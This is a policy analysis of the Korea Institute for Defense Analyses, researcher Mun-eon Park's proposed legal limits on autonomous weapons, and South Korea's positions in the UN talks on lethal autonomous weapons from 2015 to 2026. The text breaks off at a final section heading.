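# The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses on autonomous weapons, and South Korea's position at the United Nations

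## KIDA, autonomous weapons and the UN talks

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) is a government-funded research institute in Seoul that studies defence policy and advises policymakers. One of its researchers, the international lawyer Mun-eon Park, has written on when armed forces may lawfully use autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The South Korean government takes positions on these weapons at the United Nations, where states have discussed them since 2014. It speaks at talks in Geneva under a 1980 weapons treaty and votes in the General Assembly in New York.

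The views of Park, KIDA and the government are easy to confuse. A researcher at a state institute can argue for a rule that the institute has never endorsed and that the government would resist, so it matters who is speaking and how they are connected to the others.

### What an autonomous weapon is

A machine gun on a border fence is a remotely operated weapon if a soldier watches through its camera, picks a target and fires, however far away the soldier is. The same gun is an autonomous weapon if the soldier only switches it on and software then identifies a target and opens fire. Some systems can work in either mode, and someone inspecting the gun from outside could not tell which mode its owner intends to use.

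The definition does not cover autonomy in other functions, so an aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but waits for a person to approve each shot falls outside it. People still decide where to send an autonomous weapon, for how long and against what type of target, but nobody chooses the particular target or the moment of attack.

UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and states have argued for years over which weapons it covers. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to diplomats in New York, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch listed the points of disagreement: whether to include defensive systems already in service, what part a human operator must play, and whether a weapon has to be lethal to qualify. The first question matters a good deal to any army that already relies on automated defences.

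### The law of armed conflict and human control

The states in the talks accept that the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, covers autonomous weapons. Their expert group concluded this at its first meeting in 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the group's work. Most of the argument is based on three rules.

- **Distinction** obliges an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
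- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the incidental harm to civilians that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precaution** requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

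Distinction, proportionality and precaution each pose a different problem for software. Distinction is partly a matter of sensors and classification, which could in principle improve. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against a military gain whose worth depends on the commander's wider plan, and there is no agreed scale to program. Precaution is difficult because circumstances change between launch and impact, and a weapon that searches a wide area for hours leaves more time for its operator's assumptions to become wrong.

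A commander cannot pass these duties to the weapon. According to Digital Watch, the chair's summary of the expert group's 2020 session proposed as a possible point of consensus that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". This is the reason for the demand for meaningful human control, which requires people to understand what the weapon will do, supervise it and be able to stop its attacks. Few governments object to this general idea, but governments disagree about how much control is enough and at what stage someone has to exercise it.

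In den Bosch asked the New York meeting whether it counts as human intervention if an operator takes the device out of its box before use. "Probably not", he answered, but he conceded that drawing the line was hard. His draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which makes the amount of control depend on the situation. A weapon that intercepts missiles over open sea would presumably need less than one that flies over a town. The draft also listed restrictions that are easier for a lawyer or engineer to check, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. Another clause would stop the system from altering its own mission without human control.

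A limit on time or area reduces what can go wrong after launch even if nobody is watching. Supervision, however, requires a working communications link, which an enemy can jam, and a person with time to think, which a fast engagement can prevent. Park emphasizes people's ability to interrupt an attack, and in a note published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025), he would prohibit in principle any weapon over which no human control remains.

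### Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework treaty and, so far, five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon or its effects. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would fit this structure but would bind only the states that consented to it. In den Bosch counted 128 parties to the CCW in 2025 and stressed that they include all the major military powers, unlike the parties to some other weapons treaties.

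The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is a negotiating body of government delegations. Other states, campaign groups and academics may attend as observers. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), an account by observers from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, treats the expert group as the main international forum on the subject.

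The group works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. It ended its 2020 round, which ran into April 2021, without agreeing on a substantive report, and its sessions later in 2021 also failed to produce agreed conclusions, as Digital Watch records. Governments' proposals at that stage ranged from a binding treaty to no new law. Under the present mandate, which the parties agreed in 2023, the group must formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result should be a treaty or something less binding. The group must report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, as in den Bosch told the New York meeting.

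No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, which adopts them by a simple majority, or by two-thirds if it treats the question as an important one under the UN Charter. These resolutions can call for a treaty, request a report from the Secretary-General or convene consultations, as resolution 79/62 did for the 2025 meeting in New York, but they are recommendations and cannot oblige any state to give up a weapon.

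A vote can still change what happens next, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty in 2013, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. This precedent is known both to states that dislike the pace of the Geneva talks and to those that prefer Geneva because of its consensus rule.

Austria has led much of the work in New York. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, remarks to a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments, its ambassador Alexander Kmentt (2026) argued that one forum is not enough for the full range of issues, especially when they include military uses of AI other than weapons. In den Bosch agreed that outside meetings can take up subjects for which his group has neither the mandate nor the time. On the weapons themselves, he would rather take extra time and keep everybody on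 board than accept a "relatively quick fix" with little support among the militarily significant states.

Both men have a point, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of a rule. If it is meant to restrain the armies most likely to field these weapons, a text their governments reject will achieve little at first. If it is meant to set a standard that might later put pressure on reluctant states, waiting for those states to consent lets them decide when it is adopted. South Korea has spoken in favor of the CCW, praising the convention's "flexibility to adapt to an evolving security landscape" in a working paper for the parties (Republic of Korea, 2025).

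### KIDA and the people who speak for Seoul

KIDA dates from 1979 and has its own statute. The Korea Legislation Research Institute, which publishes Korean laws in English, lists the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses Act among the 96 laws and decrees that fall under the Ministry of National Defense. The same list includes the act that regulates mines and certain other conventional weapons. The CCW covers the same field, so the ministry has a direct interest in decisions made under the CCW in Geneva. KIDA's recruitment notice for early 2026, *2026년도 상반기 정기 채용공고* (2026), describes the institute as a government-funded research body whose purpose is to contribute to rational defence policy.

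The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* classes KIDA as one of the ministry's public institutions, alongside the national war memorial and a job-training institute for soldiers leaving the forces. KIDA's assigned functions include studying the security environment, military strategy, weapons selection, acquisition, personnel and defence technology, and giving technical advice on information systems. The list does not include diplomacy or arms control negotiation. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Korea Institute for Defence Analyses*, gives the institute's affiliation as "independent". This is hard to reconcile with its government budget and a statute that places it under the defence ministry, unless the word means only that KIDA belongs to no university or party.

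Some of KIDA's work directly informs government decisions. In 2021, when the authorities were considering a light aircraft carrier, Asia Business Daily's *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development* reported that KIDA would carry out the feasibility study, which was to check the project's total cost before the government sent its budget to the National Assembly. KIDA's remit also includes artificial intelligence. Its *직무기술서*, a job description for a senior researcher, places the post in an emerging-security office that covers AI, cyber, space and maritime questions.

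KIDA says it carries out more than 200 research projects a year, and it publishes summaries of selected ones. A commissioned study on the Geneva talks could therefore exist without any public record, so its absence from KIDA's website would prove little.

The talks have left a better record of who attends. The participants' list for the expert group's 2019 sessions, which UNODA (2019), the UN's disarmament office, issued, names six people for South Korea:

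| Delegate | Post in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Jankeun Lee | Deputy permanent representative in Geneva, head of delegation |
| Soonhee Choi | Counsellor, Geneva |
| Euilim Jin | Second secretary, foreign ministry, Disarmament and Nonproliferation Division |
| Jongkyung Lee | Defence attaché and disarmament coordinator, embassy in Switzerland |
| Joonkoo Yoo | Research professor, Korea National Diplomatic Academy |
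| Mun-eon Park | Research fellow (lieutenant-colonel), KIDA |

Foreign ministry diplomats led the delegation and spoke for the state. The defence side had an attaché and Park, a uniformed lawyer from the defence ministry's research institute. Nobody on the South Korean list came from the defence ministry's headquarters, whereas Japan listed around ten people from its defence ministry, armed forces and procurement agency that year. This suggests that the foreign ministry coordinated South Korea's position and drew on the defence establishment for expertise, though the list doesn't show who drafted what. The foreign ministry's diplomats at the permanent mission in New York also cast the country's votes there.

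Park's place in that delegation is the clearest documented link between KIDA and Seoul's work at the UN. His biography at HCSS records that he became a military lawyer in 2001 and received his doctorate from Seoul National University in February 2019, a month before the year's first session in Geneva. His thesis examined whether international law permits autonomous weapons and how it should regulate them. He retired from the forces as a colonel in March 2020, works at KIDA, and has lectured on autonomous weapons to diplomats and senior officers. These roles gave him access to policymakers, but that does not establish that they took his advice. His later papers are not government statements just because he served on the delegation.

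The defence ministry has also sought such discussion outside KIDA. In October 2023 it supported an international seminar in Seoul on autonomous weapons, organised by the Korean Association of International Security and Cooperation, according to ISDP's *Mats Engman participated in an international seminar on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023).

### Why South Korea wants autonomy

In *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, a paper for a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, Choi (2026) names three pressures behind South Korea's military AI: North Korea's advancing nuclear and missile forces, a shrinking population that leaves fewer people to stand guard, and the planned transfer of wartime command from the United States to South Korea, targeted for 2028.

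Front-line units at the border, including the 22nd Infantry Division, already use AI to analyse surveillance footage in place of some of the sentries who used to watch it. The military also wants AI to identify and track targets for the "Kill Chain", its plan for striking North Korean missile launchers before they fire. One stated goal is to speed up strike decisions. An upgraded command system for joint operations with American forces, which includes automated decision support, should be ready in 2029, a year after the target date for the transfer of command.

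Most of this is surveillance and advice to commanders, and rules on autonomous weapons would apply to it only where the software is part of the weapon or its attack. Industry's plans are closer to what such rules would cover. Choi lists a loitering weapon from Hanwha, due in 2029, that would use AI in flight to detect targets and launch attack drones at them. He also lists an AI pilot from Korea Aerospace Industries for use with the KF-21 fighter after 2030. Whether the Hanwha weapon would count as autonomous depends on whether a person approves each strike, which Choi does not specify.

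South Korea's 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving is 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's figure. This is about a fifth of one per cent of total defence spending, which the Ministry of National Defense, in *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*, puts at 65.9 trillion won for 2026, up 7.5 per cent. In January 2026 the ministry created a deputy minister's post to oversee the adoption of AI and a planning bureau to run AI and data policy. These changes may be a better sign of its intentions than the amount it is spending.

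All this gives Seoul reason to be wary of a strict treaty. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, so a new protocol that South Korea accepted would bind only the South on the peninsula. But unrestrained automation is also dangerous there. Choi warns that imperfect systems may trigger unintended escalation and that faster decisions leave less time to communicate with the other side. Networked forces are also vulnerable to electronic attack. If North Korea attacked a single command hub, intending only limited damage, Seoul or Washington could mistake this for the start of a much larger attack and respond accordingly.

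## Mun-eon Park's rules for when autonomous weapons may be used

Park (2025), in *Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations*, complains that debate on military AI has stuck to abstract principles. He instead describes specific situations in which an army may use an autonomous weapon and others in which it should not. He wrote the note for an expert series attached to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. Britain's foreign ministry paid for the series, and the experts chose their own topics. The commission's chair, Yun Byung-se, is a former South Korean foreign minister, according to The Korea Times' *AI risks in warfare demand new global rules* (2025), but that does not make the note South Korean policy. According to a disclaimer, the series does not represent the commission's views as a whole, and the note mentions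 KIDA only in Park's biography at the end.

The law bans some weapons outright because of their inherent effects and forbids unlawful uses of the rest. Park puts AI weapons in the second group. He thinks a machine that kills a person does not necessarily violate human dignity if the attack complies with the law of armed conflict. He would let AI used for logistics, medical care, training and other non-weapon purposes follow civilian standards, but would restrict AI built solely to watch civilians or to develop weapons of mass destruction.

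### Control and responsibility

Park concedes that human control is not a legal concept, but he relies on it because of its connection with blame. Before holding someone liable for an unlawful killing, whether intentional or negligent, a court will ask if that person could have foreseen it. If a weapon chose its victim with no human control, Park argues, the person who launched it could not have foreseen the result. The court would then probably find no causal link between the launch and the killing, and nobody would be held liable.

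A commander can foresee a type of accident without foreseeing the particular one, which weakens Park's argument. Someone who releases a weapon over a town, knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack, can still foresee that it may kill civilians, and a court could find fault in the decision to release it. The state also remains responsible for what its armed forces do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that targeting mistakes will always leave an accountability gap. Park's reasoning is strongest for crimes that require intent, because a prosecutor would struggle to connect a commander's state of mind with what the weapon attacked.

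Park calls human control nominal when an operator approves attacks without being able to understand or review the information behind them. Formally, the operator has killed the enemy soldier, but Park regards the weapon as the actual killer, and in this case he does see a violation of human dignity. He cites a 2023 working paper by the State of Palestine and his own doctoral thesis on this point.

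Park proposes reviewing weapons under nominal control in the same way as autonomous ones. Since he would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose decisions people cannot understand or review in time, a weapon under nominal control would fail almost by definition. An army could not avoid the rules just by having an officer press an "approve" button. Park doesn't say how many seconds or minutes of review are enough, which a force planning to hit missile launchers before they fire would most need to know.

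### People and targets

Park expects software using video, sound and biometric data to distinguish armed soldiers in uniform from civilians well, perhaps better than people do. Militia without uniforms are harder to identify, as are medics, chaplains and soldiers who can no longer fight. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack, but states and courts have not settled what counts as taking part, which may include carrying supplies or gathering intelligence. Software would have to decide such cases without a agreed legal answer, and would also have to recognise people whom the enemy is using as human shields against their will.

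He would therefore allow autonomous weapons where only enemy combatants are present, or where combatants and civilians clearly look different. He would prohibit them where soldiers, irregular fighters and protected civilians mix, as they do in urban warfare. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, gives this some support, reporting that the autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan do not reliably tell civilians from fighters in cities.

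Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics of this kind misunderstand the principle of distinction. An artillery shell cannot recognise anybody, and its lawful use depends on where the gunners aim it. Park's rule partly survives this objection because it concerns where a commander sends the weapon. But the rule also seems to bar a commander from sending a weapon into a city even if it attacks only tanks and never has to classify a person.

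The rule is also too loose, because it doesn't protect soldiers who are surrendering. Park lists them among the hard cases, but he allows autonomous weapons in areas with "only enemy combatants." A soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is still in uniform, and he may be miles from any civilian. He depends on an operator who is watching and can stop the attack.

Park's rules for objects start with military installations and munitions, which an autonomous weapon may attack. He distinguishes targets planners chose in advance from targets of opportunity, which turn up during a mission, and time-limited targets, which will soon be gone. Sensitive targets are those whose destruction could cause great damage, loss of life or economic harm, and here he cites the treaty article that protects dams and nuclear power stations. Dual-use sites, such as a broadcasting station or an ordinary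 power plant, serve civilians but may also serve the enemy's forces.

His discussion and his final recommendations do not always agree:

| Situation | In Park's discussion | In his recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, irregular fighters and civilians mixed together | Limited, with human authorisation in doubtful cases | Prohibited |
| Targets of opportunity and time-limited targets | Allowed under continuous human control | Limited |
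| Sensitive targets | Allowed only if an authorising officer approves | Prohibited |
| Dual-use sites | Allowed with human approval | Prohibited |

Park does not explain the differences, and for dual-use sites he goes from approving the weapons' use to prohibiting it within two paragraphs. The differences may come from what he means by "autonomous". He uses the usual definition, that the weapon needs no human intervention after activation, but he also wants an operator to follow its decisions in real time and be able to stop it. This is compatible with the definition, because the weapon acts unless the operator intervenes.

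Park does not say whether a person must approve each strike at the moment of attack or only approve the target before launch. If the weapon must wait for approval of each strike, it is remotely operated for that attack, because someone has intervened after activation. If an officer approves the target before launch, the weapon can still do the rest alone. If Park means approval at the moment of attack, an army may not strike a power plant with the weapon in autonomous mode but may do so when the same weapon waits for a human decision, and most of the contradiction disappears. If he means approval before launch, the contradiction remains. The first reading fits his insistence that people review the weapon's information, but a government would have to rewrite these passages to turn the note into orders for its troops.

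### Counting buildings and lives

Many states hold that the military advantage in a proportionality assessment means the benefit of an attack considered as a whole. But for autonomous weapons, Park would count only the advantage that comes directly from destroying or neutralising the target, because strategic benefits can be interpreted so broadly that they could excuse any amount of civilian harm.

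Park then says that people can compare the value of property by arithmetic, but not the value of lives. They can value military buildings and munitions from their number, area and type, and compare the result with the value of civilian buildings. He writes that the lives of a commander-in-chief and a civilian are equally precious, though they may differ in military advantage, and he does not want a weapon to make that judgement. Arithmetic is also impossible when an attack would kill enemy soldiers and destroy civilian property, but he would allow such an attack on grounds of military necessity unless the damage to civilians is significant.

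Park summarises this in a table with several merged cells. The version here repeats the shared entries and applies "depending on situation" to both rows in which combatants die, as his text suggests.

| Military advantage | No civilian damage | Civilian facility destroyed | Civilian casualties | Civilian facility destroyed and civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military facility destroyed | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
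| Enemy combatants killed | Possible | Depends on situation | Impossible | Impossible |
| Military facility destroyed and combatants killed | Possible | Depends on situation | Impossible | Impossible |

Even where the table has "possible", Park requires that the military advantage clearly outweigh the civilian loss, and he rules out attacks that would do significant and prolonged environmental damage. For attacks that would kill both civilians and enemy combatants, the table has "impossible", but in the text he calls only for limits and human approval. Here too, the table makes sense as a rule for the autonomous mode alone.

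The calculation is doubtful even for buildings, because an object's price is a poor guide to its military worth. An old bridge may have almost no monetary value and still be vital to an army that has to cross it. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, says proportionality demands "complex, contextual, and sophisticated judgment". Park also leaves out, for now, most harm that reaches civilians slowly or indirectly through damage to electricity, water or sanitation, because it is hard to predict. He would include it where it is clear or as the technology improves. Until then, the calculation would understate the harm to civilians from some attacks.

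On civilian deaths, however, Park is stricter than existing law, which forbids only excessive harm, so a commander can lawfully attack while expecting a civilian to die. Park would bar autonomous weapons from such attacks, which means software would never be used to weigh a life against a military gain. It would also be easier for an investigator to check compliance with this rule than to reconstruct how a commander judged proportionality.

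Park's rule could lead to more civilian deaths when the alternative to an autonomous weapon is more harmful. If an autonomous munition would probably kill one bystander and the only other weapon available, an artillery battery, would probably kill four, the rule would forbid the commander to use the munition. Yet the duty of precaution favours the feasible means that does least harm to civilians, and Park himself accepts that AI can reduce civilian casualties in some cases. He gives no figure for how likely a death must be before it counts as "anticipated". If any chance above zero is enough, the rule would allow autonomous weapons to be used against few targets outside deserts and the open sea.

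### Software, lost contact and weapons of mass destruction

Park applies the duty of precaution to the whole life of a weapon, from design and production to operator training and the response to accidents. He would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons unless their software has been properly tested and validated. Because deep learning systems are essentially black boxes, he wants people to be able to examine their outputs, which is less demanding than requiring an explanation of how the network reached them. He would also require operators to know what the weapon can do and how to correct a fault.

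One way to enforce this is the legal review that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires when states develop or acquire a new weapon. Park goes further and recommends prohibiting use when the result is unpredictable in the fog of war. Taken literally, that would prohibit using autonomous weapons in most battles, but his examples cover only unvalidated software and weapons whose capabilities the operators cannot verify.

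Under Park's rules, a weapon that loses contact during an operation may no longer use lethal force and may defend itself only by non-lethal means. Park does not accept safeguards programmed in advance as a substitute for a working link. This follows from his view of control, but it has a serious drawback that he does not discuss. A weapon that can fight without a radio link is attractive because enemies jam radio links, and an enemy who knew of the rule could use a jammer to stop the weapon from using lethal force.

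He applies the same rule underwater, where an unmanned submarine that is out of contact may clear mines but may not fire torpedoes. He would prohibit a torpedo attack on a warship far from any merchant shipping, even though the attack would pass every test in his table, so the prohibition has little to do with danger to civilians.

Park would also bar AI from deciding whether to use nuclear, biological or other weapons of mass destruction, even in self-defence, because an error would do too much damage. Yun has also warned of a particular danger with nuclear weapons, The Korea Times reported in December 2025. Park's wording does not clearly cover software that only gives a leader warnings or recommendations, though a leader with a few minutes to decide might have only nominal control. Park leaves the rule out of his five closing recommendations.

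### An invented example: the drone and the warehouse

In this invented example, an army sends an autonomous drone to attack an artillery position that its planners have already identified. The explosion will probably destroy an empty civilian warehouse beside the guns. The army has tested the software, and an operator is watching over a live link.

The guns are a planned military target and the only people nearby are uniformed soldiers, so Park's rules on people and targets permit the attack. If the crew are away, the first row of the table applies, and the drone may attack as long as the guns are clearly worth more than the warehouse. If the crew are at their guns, the last row applies, and whether the drone may attack depends on how much the building matters to civilians. The rules would probably permit the attack if the building were an abandoned shed, but might not if it were a town's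 only grain store, even one that was empty before the harvest.

A man in work clothes then walks into the warehouse. The drone may easily recognise him as a civilian, and the rule on distinction would still let it attack the guns. The proportionality table would forbid the drone to attack, because the army now expects a civilian casualty. The drone has to wait until he leaves, or the operator has to take over the decision with enough time and information to make it properly. Under existing law, the commander would judge whether one man's death was excessive in relation to stopping the guns, and it might well not be if they were shelling a town.

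If the enemy then jams the radio link, Park's rules forbid the drone to attack, even if the man has left and its software has correctly registered this, because the operator can no longer see what is happening or call off the strike. Under existing law, which has no separate prohibition for a lost link, the question would be what precautions the army had taken. Park does not say what should happen to a missile that the drone released a second before the jamming began.

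### Park's other papers and KIDA's publications

Much of the note's content predates it. The proportionality table comes from *The Concept of Autonomous Weapon System and Principle of Proportionality*, an article Park published in the Korean Journal of International Law in 2019, the year of his doctorate. He already had a post at KIDA but was still a serving officer, and neither the article nor his doctoral thesis is a KIDA publication.

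Park wrote *Study on Development of Autonomous Weapon System and Reality of R.O.K. Military* as a doctoral student, and Seoul National University's Center for Law & Technology published it. He examined whether existing law could govern weapons without human control and whether their use would violate the principles of distinction, proportionality and chivalry. He also compared South Korea's programmes with those of countries including the United States, China and North Korea. He concluded that South Korea needed to develop such weapons, citing the shortage of troops, economic growth and North Korea's asymmetric forces. He had therefore long taken the military case for autonomy seriously when he set out his prohibitions in 2025.

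Park's argument about foreseeability draws on *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Command Responsibility*, which appeared in the Seoul International Law Journal in 2024. His HCSS biography names four papers besides the proportionality article, without giving their dates or publishers. Two are about military command in Korea, including wartime operational control. Another compares international law, domestic regulations and foreign practice on the legal review of weapons, and the last covers the international discussion of autonomous weapons and how the Korean military should prepare. The titles suggest that Park is interested in what the armed forces should do in practice, but they don't show that any of the papers came from KIDA.

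KIDA's own recent publications are mostly about subjects other than autonomous weapons. The six articles in the second 2026 issue of its English-language journal cover subjects including alliance burden-sharing, the South China Sea and nuclear asymmetry in Korea. Between May and December 2025, its policy newsletter for readers abroad, including members and staff of the US Congress, covered shipbuilding, supply chains, defence exports and the alliance with the United States. The closest it came to autonomous weapons was a December piece on the growing threat from North Korean drones. KIDA does publish on arms control, as in a March 2025 item on cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons.

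Searches in Korean and English found no work on autonomous weapons by any other KIDA author. The public record of KIDA's thinking on the subject therefore consists mainly of Park's work, and he has published his main papers outside KIDA.

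## South Korea in the Geneva talks, 2015 to 2026

At the CCW's 2015 meeting in Geneva, the South Korean delegation said it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". It said such weapons might malfunction, raised ethical concerns, and could leave a gap in accountability.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty, quoted these words in a letter to Kang Kyung-wha, then South Korea's foreign minister. KAIST, a South Korean science university, and the arms maker Hanwha Systems had just opened a joint research centre for AI and defence, and the campaign wanted to know whether the centre would develop fully autonomous weapons. It asked the South Korean government to explain at the next Geneva session how people would keep control over the choice of targets, and suggested a national law against developing such weapons.

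The 2015 statement committed Seoul to very little. Seoul could be wary of autonomous weapons and still oppose a ban on them, and the delegation did not say how much control would be enough. Seoul had also spoken of using robots to protect soldiers in dangerous work, such as removing improvised bombs.

### Joint papers with the United States and its allies

South Korea filed its most detailed texts jointly with other governments. It submitted the earliest, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Much of that paper repeats language the expert group had already agreed. The six governments added practices such as testing weapons in realistic conditions, training operators to understand a system's limits, and building in self-destruct mechanisms. Parties would "intend to" apply these practices "as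 appropriate" and would share their experience voluntarily.

The six thought their principles were most relevant when an operator activates a weapon without first identifying a specific target and relies on it to select and engage targets. A missile fired at a particular ship would be of less concern, even if it steers itself to the ship. The expert group made a similar distinction four years later.

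In March 2023 the six sponsoring governments turned much of this material into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Poland joined them in a second revision, which appears in UNODA's list of documents for that year. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had also signed by the time the sponsors filed the articles again in 2024, bringing the total to ten, according to *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament advocacy group Reaching Critical Will. South Korea sponsored all three versions.

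| Article | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons nobody could use lawfully | Prohibits certain designs; calls for testing and legal review during development |
| 2 | Relying on autonomous functions | Requires good faith and due diligence |
| 3 | Distinction | Requires an intention to strike military objectives, and adequate reliability |
| 4 | Proportionality | Forbids use when the commander expects excessive civilian harm |
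| 5 | Precautions | Requires commanders and planners to assess which precautions are feasible |
| 6 | Accountability | Calls for training, a responsible chain of command, and investigation of incidents |
| 7 | Legal status | Creates no new obligation |

Article 1 prohibits states from designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or to spread terror among them. It also prohibits designing one for attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or for attacks that would not be the responsibility of its commanders and operators. States may develop other autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the weapons' effects as far as distinction and proportionality require.

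Because of the word "invariably", that prohibition would not cover a weapon designed for attacks that did excessive harm nine times out of ten, though such a weapon might well fail the test of predictable effects. The clause on responsibility is harder to interpret. Commanders are already responsible for the attacks they order, so a government could argue that the clause covers no weapon, while a stricter lawyer might apply it to any weapon whose behaviour nobody could foresee.

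The other articles regulate use and leave much to the commander's judgment. Whether a soldier may lawfully rely on an autonomous function can depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Article 3 also covers a commander who operates a weapon within a particular place to keep enemy forces out, provided the place is itself a military objective. An automated gun guarding a strip of the Korean border could fit this description, though the draft doesn't mention Korea.

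Article 5 lists monitoring the weapon as one possible precaution, alongside warnings and a change of time or place. An army could leave a weapon unmonitored if it judged monitoring infeasible. The article also says that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon when doing so could itself be a feasible precaution.

The seven articles do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which Seoul had used in 2015. The most detailed proposal South Korea has co-sponsored would therefore not prohibit a weapon merely because nobody supervises it after launch. The omission does not prove that Seoul had changed its position, because a joint text has to suit all its sponsors.

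Under Article 7, the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation", although they look like a treaty. Explaining their purpose in a submission to the UN, the United States said that states should spell out how the existing rules apply to these weapons and how armies can implement them effectively. An agreed reading of the law would give military lawyers a common standard for reviewing new weapons, but it would do little for a government that thinks the existing law is inadequate.

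One sponsor, Japan, went further on its own. In a summary of a paper Japan submitted in May 2024, its disarmament delegation in Geneva said that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement, and that the world should not accept their development or use. South Korea's national working papers of 2024 and 2025 contain no such pledge.

### The national papers of 2024 and 2025

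Both national papers are short and deal mostly with procedure. The Republic of Korea (2024) called the chair's rolling text, a draft he revised as the talks went on, "highly valuable and constructive" and looked forward to more work on it. It described the expert group as the most appropriate forum for developing rules. It also supported explaining the talks to states outside the CCW, and hoped the 2025 meeting in New York would help the expert group fulfil its mandate.

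A year later, the Republic of Korea (2025) wanted the group to focus on its mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". It did not say whose conclusion it meant, but the most likely target is the campaign to begin treaty negotiations based on the rolling text, which a group of states had backed in a joint statement that September. South Korea thanked the chair but no longer mentioned his text. For more on the way forward, it referred readers to a joint explanation of position that it and other governments had just given in the First Committee.

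Neither paper addresses how much human control a weapon needs or whether an eventual instrument should be binding. Seoul was clear about where states should hold the talks and was in no hurry to conclude them, but its view of the rules has to be inferred from the joint papers.

### The set of elements

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March 2026 the rolling text still called for context-appropriate human judgement and control. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair, in den Bosch, had moved this phrase before that month's session from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move was sensitive because several governments were willing to accept only a restatement of existing law.

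The final session opened on 31 August with 30 hours of meeting time left. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial transcript of the opening day, produced by speech recognition, so its exact wording is uncertain. Delegates spent the morning largely on paragraph 25, which describes the weapons the elements cover. China wanted to limit the paragraph to systems designed to kill people. Russia and the United States wanted it to mention lethality. Pakistan and the Red Cross worried about a clause excluding weapons whose human users had determined the "specific target or specific group of targets". They argued that if "all tanks" could be a group, the clause would exclude a weapon that searches a wide area and chooses which tank to attack.

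In den Bosch answered this on 4 September, before the report's adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he stated for the record that whether the paragraph covers a system depends on what the system can do, not on its designers' purpose. A "specific group" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. An officer who sends a munition after one column of six tanks has therefore chosen the targets, and the description doesn't cover the munition. It does cover the same munition if the officer sets it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, because the officer has chosen only a category. South Korea and its partners made a similar distinction in 2022.

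The chair then stopped the clock so that the session could run past its deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday morning, although its official date is Friday 4 September. He presented the result to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory committee the following week. Besides the description of the weapons, the elements include:

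- prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, resting on the requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The group had cut a good deal to get this far. France listed what was missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, technical standards for testing and limits on systems changing their own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said the group had run out of time on some subjects. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States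 block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two governments for weakening the report. He favours a treaty, but Austria and Panama also thought the result too weak.

States interpreted the remaining text differently. Just before adoption, Turkey said for the record that "must" in the text only reflected each state's existing obligations, and that control and human judgement set no new legal standard. It also said the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Brazil, speaking on behalf of 47 states at the start of the week, had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The transcript lists 41 of those states, and neither South Korea nor any of the other nine sponsors of the draft articles is among them.

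### What Seoul asked for in September 2026

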